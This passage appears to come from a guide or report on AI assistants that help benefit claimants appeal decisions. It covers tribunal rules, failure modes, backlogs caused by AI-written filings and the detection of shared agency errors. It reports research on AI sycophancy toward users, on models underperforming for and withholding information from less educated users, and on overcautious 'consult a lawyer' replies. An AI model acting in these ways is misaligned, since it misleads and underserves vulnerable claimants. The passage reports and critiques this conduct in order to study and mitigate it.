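The assistant has only a small role during the hearing. The Australian tribunal prohibits recording or transmitting a hearing without express permission, and the ban specifically covers AI agents. A claimant who secretly left the assistant running during a phone or video hearing would break that rule, and if it prompted her as she spoke, the panel would no longer be hearing her own evidence. If she needs software to read her notes aloud because of a disability, she should ask for permission in advance.

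The assistant can't represent her either. News On the Block's *Can I use ChatGPT (or any other AI) to represent me at the FTT?* (2026), written for property disputes in Britain's First-tier Tribunal, explains that a representative must be a person whose name and address the parties can give to the tribunal. The panel can't question a program or hold it responsible for what it submits. If the claimant notices a mistake in her letter during the hearing, she should tell the panel straight away.

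## Failures that harm the claimant and how to detect them

A claimant can correct a mistake that she notices at the hearing, but an assistant's wrong answers usually sound as confident as its correct ones, and people who need its help can't easily tell them apart. Six kinds of failure cause most of the harm. All of them leave signs that a claimant or an adviser can learn to spot, though preventing them takes time or money, or makes the assistant less useful.

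### Invented and misapplied law

A language model can cite a case that doesn't exist, because it produces likely text and legal citations are easy to imitate: they nearly always have the same parts. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists 100 confirmed or suspected British incidents of false citations. Parties without lawyers account for 64 of them, and 37 arose in the First-tier or Upper Tribunal. Some entries are disputed, and the list can't show how often people make this mistake.

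A Canadian claimant sent none of the required fortnightly reports after applying for employment insurance in July 2023, and almost two years later he asked the agency to backdate them. He cited several court decisions in support, but the tribunal found that they either didn't exist or dealt with something else, so it disregarded them and dismissed his appeal. In the Social Security Tribunal of Canada's *JF v Canada Employment Insurance Commission* (2026), the appeal division held that he had no right to another chance to correct the citations. The decision doesn't mention AI, so AI may not have produced them. A court in Nova Scotia went further and threw out a self-represented man's whole appeal after he blamed AI for misleading filings, as Mach (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI*.

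A real case can also mislead if it doesn't support the point it is cited for. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) calls this "misgrounding" and adds that legal AI systems tend to find the most frequently cited rulings rather than the most relevant ones. In January 2026, Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal criticised a taxpayer for citing non-existent cases and misrepresenting real ones (Robbie, 2026, *Tribunal slams self-represented taxpayer over non-existent cases and misused legal authorities*). *How Adjudicators Can Handle AI Submissions That Include Hallucinations* (Schumacher, 2025) describes a worker in British Columbia who relied on an out-of-date policy that didn't say what he claimed.

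The best-known error rates are out of date. In 2024, Magesh and colleagues found that even the best specialised legal research tool hallucinated in 17% of queries, and that GPT-4 gave inaccurate advice in 43% (cited in Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2026, *Make It Sound Like a Lawyer Wrote It*). One cause was that the tools cited real documents that didn't apply to the question, and newer models can still make this mistake.

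The claimant may notice a link that opens a different case, or a quotation that she can't find in the ruling. Ordinary code can look up each citation in an official database and block the letter if the case isn't there. It can also check that a regulation was in force on the date of the decision. To catch misgrounding, where a real source doesn't support the claim it is cited for, the assistant has to show the paragraph it relies on, and an adviser has to read it. The Social Security Tribunal of Canada now asks people who file AI-generated material to give each decision's official reference number and, if possible, a link, which makes the citations quicker to check.

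The main drawback is the time the adviser spends reading. A strict filter would also exclude useful rulings that aren't in any database, such as the early decisions against Robodebt. Many appeals can avoid the problem by citing no cases. The student's one-page letter needed only her payslips, her bank statements and a calculation.

### Agreeing with the claimant

Suppose a claimant writes, "The department overpaid my universal credit because of its own mistake, so it can't make me pay it back." She is wrong, because the department can recover a universal credit overpayment however it arose. An assistant that agrees with her may lead her to refuse a repayment plan and spend months on an appeal she loses.

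Researchers call this tendency to agree sycophancy. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people tend to like answers that support them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 50% more often. They did so even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. People also trusted the flattering models more, so a claimant's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant told her the truth.

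Legal advice that flatters the client can look careful. *DLawBench* (2026), which checks models' advice in simulated consultations against the court record, found that a model may accept the client's untested story and then look for law to support it. The advice then contains real legal knowledge but no independent judgement. Models can also miss a false premise without any flattery. When the consumer group Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot in 2025 about investing a £25,000 tax-free savings allowance, neither pointed out that the limit was £20,000, TechRound reports. Both products have since changed.

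The way claimants write may make the problem worse. *SWAY* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which models were much more sycophantic towards statements than questions, especially first-person statements, which a distressed person contesting a decision is likely to write. A *Nature* paper by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), also supports the earlier warning about training chatbots to be friendly.

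An adviser should be suspicious if the assistant lists no weaknesses in the case, or if it rates the case as stronger when the claimant repeats herself without adding evidence. Excessive detail can also be a sign of overconfidence. One of the lawyers who reviewed chatbot conversations for Escher and colleagues found Claude Fable 5's advice on specific steps "worrying in its certainty", because people who tried them alone would rarely succeed.

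The assistant can reduce sycophancy by separating the legal question from the conversation. It rewrites the claimant's message as a neutral question, such as "Can the department recover a universal credit overpayment that its own mistake caused?" A copy of the model that hasn't seen her messages answers the question based on the law, then writes the department's best reply to that answer. The assistant can still be kind when it explains the result, but it can't change the conclusion to please her.

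Running the model twice takes little compute. The greater risk is that the neutral question omits a relevant fact. If the question said only "a benefit", the answer could be wrong for carer's allowance, which has a different rule. The claimant should confirm the facts in the question before the assistant answers it. Some people will dislike the answer and turn to a general chatbot that agrees with them.

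### Arguments and benefits that nobody asked about

At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's benefits department awarded universal credit to some people before verifying their identity. When one claimant later failed verification, the department revised the award. Someone in that position would naturally ask an assistant how to prove her identity, and it would give her a list of documents.

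A better argument was that the department needed a legal ground to change a decision it had already made. The Upper Tribunal's *RA v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (Universal Credit)* (2024) held that a later failure to verify identity wasn't a sufficient ground by itself, because it didn't show that the original decision was mistaken about who the person was. The judge also criticised the department for not mentioning the relevant regulation in its appeal response. An assistant that worked only from the claimant's question and the department's papers would have missed the argument.

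Models tend to answer only the question they are asked. In the study by Escher and colleagues, some chatbots failed to ask accident victims about less obvious injuries and suggested opening demands that were too low. A benefits assistant would make a similar mistake if it negotiated smaller instalments on a debt that the agency couldn't prove.

The assistant can also overlook a second benefit. A woman contesting a refusal of PIP may not mention that her daughter has stopped working to look after her. If the mother wins, the daughter may qualify for carer's allowance, so the appeal could be worth much more to the household than the PIP award. The mother needs to know this before she decides whether to continue.

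The warning sign is that the assistant writes a draft before asking any questions, or responds only to the reason given in the notice. To prevent this, code rather than the model should run a short checklist in every case. The checklist should cover what power the agency used to change the award, whether the amount is right, who lives in the household, and who provides care. An adviser should also be able to see which arguments the assistant rejected and why.

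More questions mean more work for the claimant, and some are intrusive. If the checklist takes an hour, the people with the least energy will give up. Before the first filing, the assistant should ask only questions whose answers could change that filing, and ask the rest later. It should also explain why it is asking about a partner or a carer, and let the claimant skip the question if they would rather discuss it with an adviser.

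### Worse help for people who struggle to write

An assistant can harm claimants by treating their writing skill as evidence about their case. For example, two claimants have the same injury and received the same decision. One writes, "I can walk about 40 metres before the pain forces me to stop." The other writes, "leg bad since fall they stop money pls help." The assistant makes this mistake if it gives the first a detailed plan and the second a telephone number.

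*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reported that all the models tested did somewhat worse for users with less education, weaker English or both. The gap was widest for people with little formal education who weren't native English speakers. Claude also withheld information from less educated users more often, even when it answered the same questions correctly for others. These models are now out of date, so the results are no substitute for testing a current one.

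Newer models can still give different answers depending on how users present themselves. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on medical questions from 20 expert reviews of research. The chatbots found more of the reviewed studies when the user claimed to be a researcher than when the user claimed to be a patient or a doctor. Legal answers also depend on details that an inexperienced person may leave out. In the audit by Escher and colleagues, 21 of 23 models gave legal advice more often when users stated where they lived, with a median increase of 4.4 percentage points.

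Mistranslation can also create evidence against a claimant. She may write in her own language that she "lives with" her former husband, meaning that they rent separate rooms in one house. If the assistant translates this as living together as a couple, it could harm her claim, because couples must usually claim universal credit jointly. A claimant who uses a screen reader may miss a crucial date if it appears only in an image.

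The claimant may get a short, general answer, or the assistant may stop asking questions while important facts are still missing. If she keeps repeating a question or replies "ok" to everything, she may not have understood. The assistant should turn each message into a list of facts, check that list with her in her own language, and run the legal analysis on the list. Poor spelling can then affect the analysis only if it has distorted a fact. The assistant can simplify the wording at the end, but it must keep every option and condition.

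This adds a step for everyone, and the list may lose a detail from the original message, so the adviser needs both. For important evidence, the operator should pay a person who knows both languages to check the translation. The operator also needs a staffed phone line and a way to help on paper, because better answers don't help people who never use the app. In the survey by JUSTICE, 26% of people aged 18 to 24 with a legal problem had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, told Legal Futures that AI isn't helping the most excluded people and could confuse them further.

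### Too cautious, or too loyal to the agency

An assistant that makes no false statements can still be a weak advocate. If it answers each difficult question with "consult a lawyer", it doesn't help a claimant who can't afford one. Developers have sometimes built this behaviour in. Escher and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2023 principles told its model to choose the response that least resembled specific legal advice and to suggest a lawyer instead. Newer models generally do this less, but an operator worried about liability can bring the behaviour back with a few lines of instructions.

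An assistant can favour the agency because of its sources as well as its instructions, as the Ombudsman's misleading report on Robodebt illustrates. In the Upper Tribunal's *AP v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2025), a claimant disputed how the department had treated housing costs. The department wouldn't issue a reconsideration notice because a "policy issue" was involved, and the first tribunal then struck out the appeal because there was no notice. The Upper Tribunal allowed a further appeal, holding that the department's conduct could only mean it had considered whether to revise the decision. An assistant that followed the department's position would have told the claimant that no appeal was possible.

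Official wording can mislead in the same way. In *Universal credit claims 'closed' due to failure to establish identity*, Williams advises against saying that a claim has been "closed", a term the department still uses despite criticism from the Upper Tribunal. A person who reads that her claim is closed may think there is nothing to challenge, so a good assistant asks what decision the department actually made.

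Advisers can recognise this failure when an answer cites only agency guidance, copies the agency's wording or refers the claimant elsewhere without a next step. The assistant should rank legislation and binding rulings above guidance. When it tells a claimant she can't challenge a decision, it should name the rule that prevents the challenge and give the best argument against that reading of the rule. Advisers should check these answers first, because a claimant who believes one will probably never come back.

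This will produce more weak challenges, and some claimants will spend months on them. Lawyers must also spend time deciding which rulings are binding. Instructing the assistant to be bolder would take less work, but would make it more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Testers can check for this by giving it the same facts twice, once as the claimant and once as the department's representative. The tone may differ, but if the legal conclusion changes, the assistant is tailoring it to the person who asked.

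### Answers that nobody can check

After GOV.UK Chat launched in May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group tested it by asking whether someone with a pension of £33,000 would have to repay the winter fuel payment, a benefit towards heating costs. According to Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the chatbot replied that no repayment was due and only later pointed to the relevant guidance. Repayment depends on total taxable income, so a pensioner who also had rental income or savings interest might owe the money, but wouldn't find out if they stopped reading after the reassuring first sentence.

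The chatbot also misleadingly stated that giving a house to a sister would create no capital gains tax, although tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value. It answered a question about bank interest well. Government testing reportedly found that it was around 90% accurate overall, but its results on the group's smaller set of tax questions suggested a lower figure.

An assistant that answers 90% of questions correctly may still not be accurate enough for a whole case. If a claimant needs ten answers and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Accuracy on single questions can therefore make a long case look safer than it is, although the 35% isn't a forecast, because real errors aren't independent and many are trivial.

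Many people don't check what AI tells them. TechRound reports that in the Which? survey, nearly half of those who used AI to search for information trusted it to a great or reasonable extent, as did 65% of frequent users. Escher and colleagues cite research in which people without legal training often didn't verify a chatbot's answer, or asked another chatbot to verify it. The second chatbot may repeat the same common mistake.

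In *Ba v Sterling Parts* (2026), an Australian delivery driver who said he had been unlawfully dismissed filed a list of evidence. When the court ordered him to produce the documents, he produced only a termination email. The court inferred that an AI tool had written the list and that some of the documents didn't exist. The Lawyer Mag's *FCFCOA denies unlawful termination claim of man who put 'blind faith'* reports that the judge dismissed the claim, partly because the driver had obstructed the case, without deciding whether it had merit. In a benefit appeal, a list that included a non-existent doctor's letter could do similar damage.

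Advisers can rely too heavily on AI. If 45 of the 50 drafts an adviser sees in a day are right, she may stop reading closely and approve the five that are wrong. An approval within a few seconds is a warning sign, as is a claimant who can't explain in her own words what her letter asks for.

The assistant should put the condition before the conclusion and, where possible, ask for the missing fact first. A better reply about the winter fuel payment would be:

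> It depends on your total taxable income, not just your pension. Do you have any other income, such as rent, wages or savings interest?

The assistant should tell the claimant which parts of the draft she can check herself. She can compare a date with the letter and an amount with a payslip, but she can't judge whether a ruling applies to her, so that question should go to an adviser. For a sample of important cases, the adviser should write down an opinion before seeing the draft, because it is hard to form an independent one after reading a persuasive argument. These checks make the service slower, and some claimants will leave for a chatbot that answers at once.

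### When the alternative is no help

Whether a flawed assistant leaves people better off depends partly on what they would otherwise have done. Nearly all the chatbot users in the survey by JUSTICE also had other sources of help. They were less likely than other people to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%), though the survey can't show whether they used the chatbot instead of one. In American federal courts, the share of social security appeals that people brought without a lawyer fell from 6.4% to 4.0%, while self-representation rose in most other fields. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that representatives with legally capped fees handle most of these claims. For many of these claimants, the alternative to AI is a human representative.

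The evidence of worse results that Escher and colleagues cite also comes from American federal courts. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) studied complaints from people without lawyers in civil rights cases and a category of other cases under federal statutes. After ChatGPT's release, people without lawyers filed an average of 6,423 federal civil cases per quarter, up from 4,152. Cohen-Sasson used vocabulary and unusually even sentence lengths to flag complaints whose style resembled AI writing, then compared them with other complaints from the same period. The main comparison excluded complaints on standard court forms.

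| | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.01 | 4.40 |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints looked more like legal writing but did no better. The difference in wins could easily be chance, because only 47 flagged cases had a clear judgment. The difference in dismissals is less likely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that AI caused the dismissals. The flag detects a writing style rather than AI use, many recent cases are still open, and AI may have encouraged people with weaker cases to file. If more people file and the share who win stays the same, more people win in total. That matters more in British benefits tribunals, where claimants win most hearings, than in these courts, where people without lawyers rarely win.

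An invented example shows when the argument that a flawed assistant is "better than nothing" holds. Suppose an agency has wrongly refused 1,000 claims. Without an assistant, 100 people challenge the refusal and 60 win. An assistant persuades another 300 to try, and half of them win. It also wrongly tells ten of the original 100 to give up, six of whom would have won. The net gain is 144 wins, and the extra challenges put no existing award at risk because the agency had refused these claims outright.

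Suppose an assistant persuades 300 people who receive £70 a week to seek a higher award, and none of them would have done so otherwise. Sixty get £40 more, 60 lose the whole £70, and the rest see no change. The gains total £2,400 a week and the losses total £4,200. As a group, these people would have been better off without the assistant, even though as many of them won as lost.

A confident error can also stop someone from taking the right step on their own. In the Upper Tribunal's *Martin Paterson v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (UC)* (2026), a man phoned the department's helpline to claim universal credit and was wrongly told to wait three months. He claimed seven weeks later with help from a jobcentre, and the department paid him only from the date of that claim. Without the helpline's answer, he might have applied online the day he called. A chatbot could make the same mistake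 just as easily as this human service did.

An assistant that can't find a reliable answer should therefore say so and suggest a step that does no harm if it proves unnecessary. A person in Mr Paterson's position should apply straight away and let the department decide whether the claim is too early. Someone who could lose an existing award, or who is suspected of fraud, may have no safe step. They need an adviser before the assistant files anything beyond what the deadline requires.

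## Many appeals at once: overload and shared faults

An assistant that helps more people appeal also gives agencies and tribunals more work. If they fall behind, everyone waits longer, including people who have never used AI. Officials in several countries say this is already happening. But an operator that handles thousands of cases can also notice when many of them contain the same mistake, which the agency could then fix once instead of losing one appeal after another.

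### The study of agentic flooding

Agentic flooding is a surge in the number or complexity of requests to a public service that AI agents cause and that puts the service under serious strain. Schmitz and colleagues, who coined the term, count ordinary chatbots as agents. For their August 2026 study, a language model with web access searched 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries and named 2,288 services that might be affected. A case entered the dataset only if it met three conditions:

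- AI could plausibly have made requests easier to write.
- Demand had changed in a way that fitted this explanation.
- Officials or a reputable outside source had attributed the change to AI.

After human checks, 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions remained, nine of them in benefits and social protection. Requests had become more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Officials attributed the change to AI in 58 cases, and only outside sources did so in the other 26. In most cases, people had a chatbot write the text and then submitted it themselves. The researchers found no sign yet of agents using government websites on their own.

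Schmitz and colleagues say the dataset can't show that AI caused any of these surges. They looked only for services under strain, so they have no comparison group. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT's release in 2022. An official can recognise a chatbot's style in a long letter but can't tell whether the person would have written anyway. An agency may also prefer to blame chatbots for a backlog that its own mistakes created. But the study probably missed some real cases, because it excluded surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

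### Germany's social courts

The most detailed figures come from the social court in Duisburg, which hears disputes about benefits and social insurance. Sozialgericht Duisburg reports these numbers of new cases:

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | 10,146 | 8,865 | 9,770 | +10.2% |
| Emergency applications | 861 | 705 | 1,080 | +53.2% |
| Total | 11,007 | 9,570 | 10,850 | +13.4% |

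A claimant who can't wait for the main case can file an emergency application for a provisional order. The court believes AI was a major reason for the jump in these applications, which came mostly in the second half of 2025. Many applicants had no lawyer and used free chatbots because their German was poor or they couldn't find a specialist. Judges often received very long submissions that cited invented law.

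The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. Emergency applications were unusually low in 2024, and the court received fewer cases in total in 2025 than in 2021. Emergency applications about basic income support rose from 503 to 728, but there had been 1,273 in 2016. Some of the 2025 cases also arose because a regional authority had changed its policy on support assistants in nurseries, and most of those disputes were emergency cases.

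The court has coped so far. Its backlog grew by 4.4%, but lawsuits took 13.65 months on average, down from 14.8 the year before. Claimants won at least part of what they wanted in 33.4% of lawsuits, and in 17.2% of those about basic income support. The court's report gives no success rate for emergency applications, so readers can't tell whether the additional ones had merit.

Figures from other courts need similar care. Schmitz and colleagues cite a 55% rise in caseload at some German social courts. The Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung, a German judges' association, says in *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026) that this figure covers only emergency applications in North Rhine-Westphalia, the state where Duisburg is. The Landessozialgericht Berlin-Brandenburg's *Bilanz 2025* (2026) reports that new cases rose by about 16% at Berlin's social court and 9% at those in Brandenburg,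 but it doesn't mention AI.

The federal government says that it has no concrete evidence of an increase in AI-written filings and that no systematic survey exists, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*. This doesn't directly contradict the judges in Duisburg, because the government was answering a parliamentary question about courts other than the social courts, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* by von Zons, Birghan and colleagues (2026). According to the same question, one reason people might turn to chatbots is that Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with more than 11,300 in employment law.

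### Britain's "AI clog"

In November 2026, British councils, courts and members of parliament complained of an "AI clog". TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes staff facing growing workloads with no extra budget. *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), 凤凰网科技's Chinese summary of the Guardian's reporting, adds that an organisation of council lawyers said most complaints had become ten times as long, with the longest known one at about 200 pages. It also reports that a caseworker for one member of parliament estimated that half the office's emails involved AI, and that Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak. These reports provide stronger evidence of longer letters than of a large increase in their number caused by AI.

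Complaints to ombudsmen were rising before these reports. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) considered 25% more complaints in 2024–25 than two years earlier, and complaints to five similar British schemes rose by 16% to 42%, according to the PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape*. Paula Sussex, who heads the PHSO, told Parliament that her staff could see the use of AI tools in their casework, but she also pointed to the quality of public services and people's trust in them. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen complaints bodies and found a broad upward trend. He considers the evidence for AI's role circumstantial and notes that people may simply have more to complain about.

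Even judicial review, the court procedure for challenging whether official decisions are lawful, has become busier, with 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026 compared with 3,647 in the whole of 2025. The judge in charge of the Administrative Court suspects that people without lawyers are filing claims with AI. In *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, Guy and Tomlinson (2026) treat this as an open question, partly because they would expect AI to affect cheap complaints procedures first. An earlier surge supports their caution. Asylum appeals rose from 8,019 to 29,172 in a single year, and in *Why Has There Been a 264% Increase in Asylum Appeals?*, Tomlinson (2024) traced the increase mainly to the Home Office, which had made the decisions people were appealing.

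### How a backlog grows

Suppose an appeals office receives and decides 1,000 appeals a month. Appeals then rise 15%, to 1,150 a month, while the office still decides 1,000. The backlog grows by 150 a month, so after a year 1,800 more people are waiting. If the office hears cases in the order they arrive, someone who appeals at that point waits 1.8 months longer than before.

Longer letters can create a backlog even if the number of appeals stays the same. Suppose the office still receives 1,000 appeals a month, but a fifth of them now take 50% longer to decide. The average case then takes 10% more time, so the office can decide only about 909 a month. After a year, almost 1,100 more people are waiting. If the office receives 1,150 appeals a month and a fifth of them take longer, about 2,900 more people are waiting after a year.

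British tribunals have a backlog of this kind. For the past two years, tribunals overall have closed fewer cases than they received, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly April to June 2026*. The Institute for Fiscal Studies found that the number of cases resolved per sitting day had stayed broadly stable, so rising demand explains most of the backlog's growth since 2021–22. Its *Rising demand has pushed tribunal backlogs to record levels* estimates that about 13% more sitting days over four years could have offset the rise in benefit appeals.

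### Wasted time or suppressed claims

Some AI filings clearly waste public time. The German judges' association describes chatbots that advise people to ask a court for an emergency order before they have applied to the jobcentre for the benefit. Some claimants then ignore the court's requests for documents because they rely on the chatbot to handle the case. Judges still have to read everything in these filings carefully, which keeps people with urgent cases waiting.

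A procedure that takes time and expertise also keeps out people with good claims. In *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems*, mySociety, a British charity that builds tools for dealing with public bodies, calls this rationing through friction. It argues that AI removes some of this friction and that overloaded bodies may respond by creating more. Some governments have come to depend on the friction. Schmitz and colleagues point out that Britain's benefits department bases its budgets on the number of past claimants. If more eligible people claim, the resulting shortfall isn't evidence of abuse.

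The results of the additional appeals would help show which explanation fits, though the same increase can both correct injustices and waste time. Suppose 600 of the original 1,000 monthly appeals succeeded, and the additional 150 succeed half as often, at 30%. The overall success rate falls from 60% to 56%, which a manager might take as proof that AI has brought in bad cases, although 45 more people a month are getting money they are entitled to. The other 105 use hearing time and lose, and everyone waits longer.

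The German and British figures don't include separate results for appeals written with AI. So far they are clearer evidence of wasted reading time than of a rise in bad claims. Even a 60-page letter full of invented rulings may concern a debt that the claimant doesn't owe.

### Whom each response excludes

Governments had responded in over half of the 84 cases, mostly with modest steps such as guidance on using AI. They had made access harder in 14 cases and introduced their own AI tools in 21. Schmitz and colleagues expect barriers to become the usual response because a government can introduce them quickly, while redesigning a service takes years.

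| Response | Effect on the workload | People it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fewer appeals, almost at once | People with no spare money, including those whose benefit has stopped |
| Length limits | Less to read | People with complicated cases who can't summarise them without help |
| Structured forms | Officials find the facts faster | People who are offline or whose problem fits none of the boxes |
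| AI on the agency's side | Faster sorting and summarising | People with unusual facts or unclear writing |
| Fewer wrong decisions | Fewer reasons to appeal | Nobody |

Fees are the worst of these for benefit appeals, because they shut out people with strong cases who have no income but not people with hopeless cases who have savings. Fees also don't shorten the letters. Many jurisdictions prohibit charging people to apply for welfare benefits, and a fee to appeal would be hard to defend for the same reason.

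Length limits are fairer if they apply to the argument and not to the evidence. An AI assistant can cut a letter to one page in seconds, so a strict limit mostly affects people who write without an assistant. The tribunal should therefore let people explain their case by phone. People filling in structured forms need the same kind of help. The German judges' association has proposed an online route into the social courts, with assistance for people who need it.

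Wiltshire Council is considering using AI to summarize long emails and draft first replies. The German state of Lower Saxony has a project called Maki to help judges with mass proceedings. A summary can omit the one sentence a case depends on, such as a remark that the claimant came home by ferry. The official should be able to open the original, and the claimant should receive a copy of the summary in time to correct it.

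If a tribunal can't hear every case promptly, it has to choose an order. mySociety recommends openly stated criteria for rationing, and cites the British Academy, which chooses partly at random among research applications that score above a cutoff. A tribunal can publish rules that put some appeals first, such as those from people who face eviction or have no income, but it can't use a lottery to decide who is entitled to a benefit.

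Legal Futures' *Increased tribunal delays have “profound impact” on claimants* reports that the Administrative Justice Council, which advises the government and judiciary, calls getting decisions right first time "by far the most efficient and cost-effective" remedy. Suppose one faulty data match causes 300 of the 1,150 monthly appeals in the example. If the agency corrects it, the office receives 850 appeals a month. Because the office can still decide 1,000, it clears the additional 1,800 cases in a year without any claimant having to pay a fee or give up a good appeal.

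### What the assistant can do about the workload

The assistant can help most by keeping its filings to about one page, like the student's appeal. It should send each document once, use the tribunal's own form if there is one, and tell the tribunal promptly when the agency has given the claimant what she asked for. It should also answer the tribunal's questions directly. If a judge asks for a bank statement, the claimant needs to send the statement rather than more argument about her rights.

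Before filing, the assistant should check that the claimant has completed the earlier steps. In the German examples, it would ask whether she has applied to the jobcentre and, if she wants unemployment benefit, whether she has registered as unemployed. It should also reserve emergency applications for real emergencies. German courts require applicants to show both that the claim is probably valid and that they can't wait.

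An appeal is hopeless if the tribunal has no power to give the claimant what she wants, or if she has no arguable case under binding law. The assistant shouldn't draft such an appeal. It should explain the obstacle, offer a step that might work, such as a complaint or a new claim, and let an adviser check its refusal before any deadline passes. If an appeal is merely weak, the claimant should decide whether to bring it, however busy the tribunal is.

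### Finding a fault that many people share

Every closed case gives the operator a little information about the agency. If the operator records the benefit, the type of error and the result the same way each time, it can count how often each type of error occurs.

Suppose that 8 of every 100 successful appeals usually concern travel records that wrongly suggest someone has moved abroad. One month, 30 of 100 do. If the underlying share is still 8%, the number will vary around 8 from month to month. The standard deviation, which measures the usual size of this variation, is

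√(100 × 0.08 × 0.92) ≈ 2.7.

The month's 30 cases are 22 more than expected, or about eight standard deviations (22 ÷ 2.7) above normal. If such cases were independent, the chance of 30 or more in a month would be less than one in seven billion, so something has almost certainly changed.

The calculation can't show that the agency made a new mistake, because the increase could have other causes. A charity for migrants may have started recommending the assistant, the tribunal may have heard a group of similar cases in the same week, or an update may have made the assistant better at recognising travel cases. An adviser should read a sample of the files and look for something they have in common, such as the same data source, letter template or missing return journey. Asking other advice organisations whether they have seen the same increase also helps.

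A small service needs to collect data for longer to tell a pattern from chance. If it has only ten successful appeals a month and three are about travel records, that is also 30%, but it would happen by chance in about one month in 25. Several charities could pool their counts to detect a pattern sooner. Large services risk false alarms because they track many types of error at once. With 200 types and an alarm set at three standard deviations, chance alone would trigger roughly three false alarms a year, and more if many of the types were rare.

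British benefit appeals also take so long that a fault that started in January might not show up in successful appeals until autumn. The operator should therefore also count new cases and decisions that agencies reverse at internal review. These early counts include claims that will turn out to be wrong, but they can help an adviser decide where to look. The operator should check lost appeals for clusters too, since a cluster may come from a mistake by the assistant.

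### Consent and anonymity

A claimant who asks for help with her own child benefit hasn't agreed to take part in a campaign. The operator should ask separately whether it may count her case, whether a lawyer may contact her about a joint challenge, and whether that lawyer may see her file. As with the reuse of transcripts, refusing any of these must not affect the help she gets.

The operator can count cases using only the month, the benefit, the type of error and the result, without names or transcripts. Even these details can identify someone in a small place, for example if only one family there lost its child benefit after a flight. The operator should combine small groups before it publishes anything, and keep the list that links numbers to people away from the agency and the partner charities.

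A joint challenge can also conflict with a claimant's own interests. If the agency offers to restore her payments in full, her lawyers may want her to refuse, because accepting would end the case before a court can rule on the fault. The choice is hers, and somebody who isn't running the joint challenge should advise her. Lawyers can reduce the pressure on her to refuse by preparing several similar cases. She should keep her own appeal going unless a lawyer confirms that joining the group protects her deadline.

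### Ombudsman, test case or class action

The charity mySociety describes a benefit application as having a private benefit, because it helps almost only the applicant. Other requests also help people who didn't make them. For example, mySociety's website WhatDoTheyKnow publishes freedom of information requests with the answers, so the next person can read an answer instead of asking again. mySociety wants public bodies to create more of these collective benefits through better statistics on what people complain about and a stronger ombudsman who can seek collective fixes.

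Appeals about a shared fault suit this approach well. The operator can ask the agency how many people it has matched with travel records and how many matches proved correct, then publish the answer. The operator can also ask the agency to review every affected decision, including decisions about people who never appealed. Many of these people will not have used an assistant, and some will have given up after the first letter. The agency still has to check each person's entitlement, because some of the matches will be right.

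If the agency refuses, the best route depends on the fault. An ombudsman suits complaints about bad procedures, such as stopping payments before asking any questions. In *New Ombudsman strategy aims to turn complaints into catalyst for public service* (2026), PHSO promises to use complaints to drive changes across whole systems. An ombudsman is free for the claimant but depends on what the agency discloses, and its caseload is growing too.

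A test case is a good way to settle a disputed point of law if it can reach a court or tribunal high enough for its ruling to bind later decisions. Hundreds of tribunal losses didn't stop Robodebt, because none of them bound the agency in other people's cases. In countries that allow class actions, they suit cases where the agency has already taken money from many people in the same way. A class action can recover sums too small to justify separate lawsuits, but people may wait years for payment.

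### How institutions resist

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) examines 43 disputes, including some over benefits, exam grades and facial recognition, in which people made specific demands of those responsible for an AI system. In these disputes, institutions commonly denied responsibility, played down the harm, restricted who could challenge them, defended the algorithm, kept evidence secret, or made small concessions while delaying real change. The researchers chose well-documented public disputes, so the study can't show how common each response is in general, but it can help claimants prepare for these responses.

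Arkansas used several of these tactics to defend an algorithm that set people's hours of home care. Officials called it "much more objective" than human assessors. They pointed out that some people had received more hours, although almost half had their hours cut substantially. They also argued that claimants had to finish their internal appeals before going to court, but the state's supreme court rejected that argument. When they made concessions, they adjusted individual claimants' cases but resisted a wider audit.

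For the travel records, the operator can count in advance how many families lost money and for how long, and give those figures if the agency answers that most travellers were unaffected. If the agency blames the department that supplied the records, the claimants can show which body decided to stop the payments. The claimants should also file their own appeals on time, so that nobody can dismiss a joint challenge because they skipped a step.

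Claimants may need a different legal argument when a formula is secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the due process case described earlier, Idaho claimed that its budget formula was a trade secret, but the claimants didn't have to prove first that the formula was wrong. Pi and colleagues recommend arguing about fair procedure because a purely technical dispute lets the institution choose the terms.

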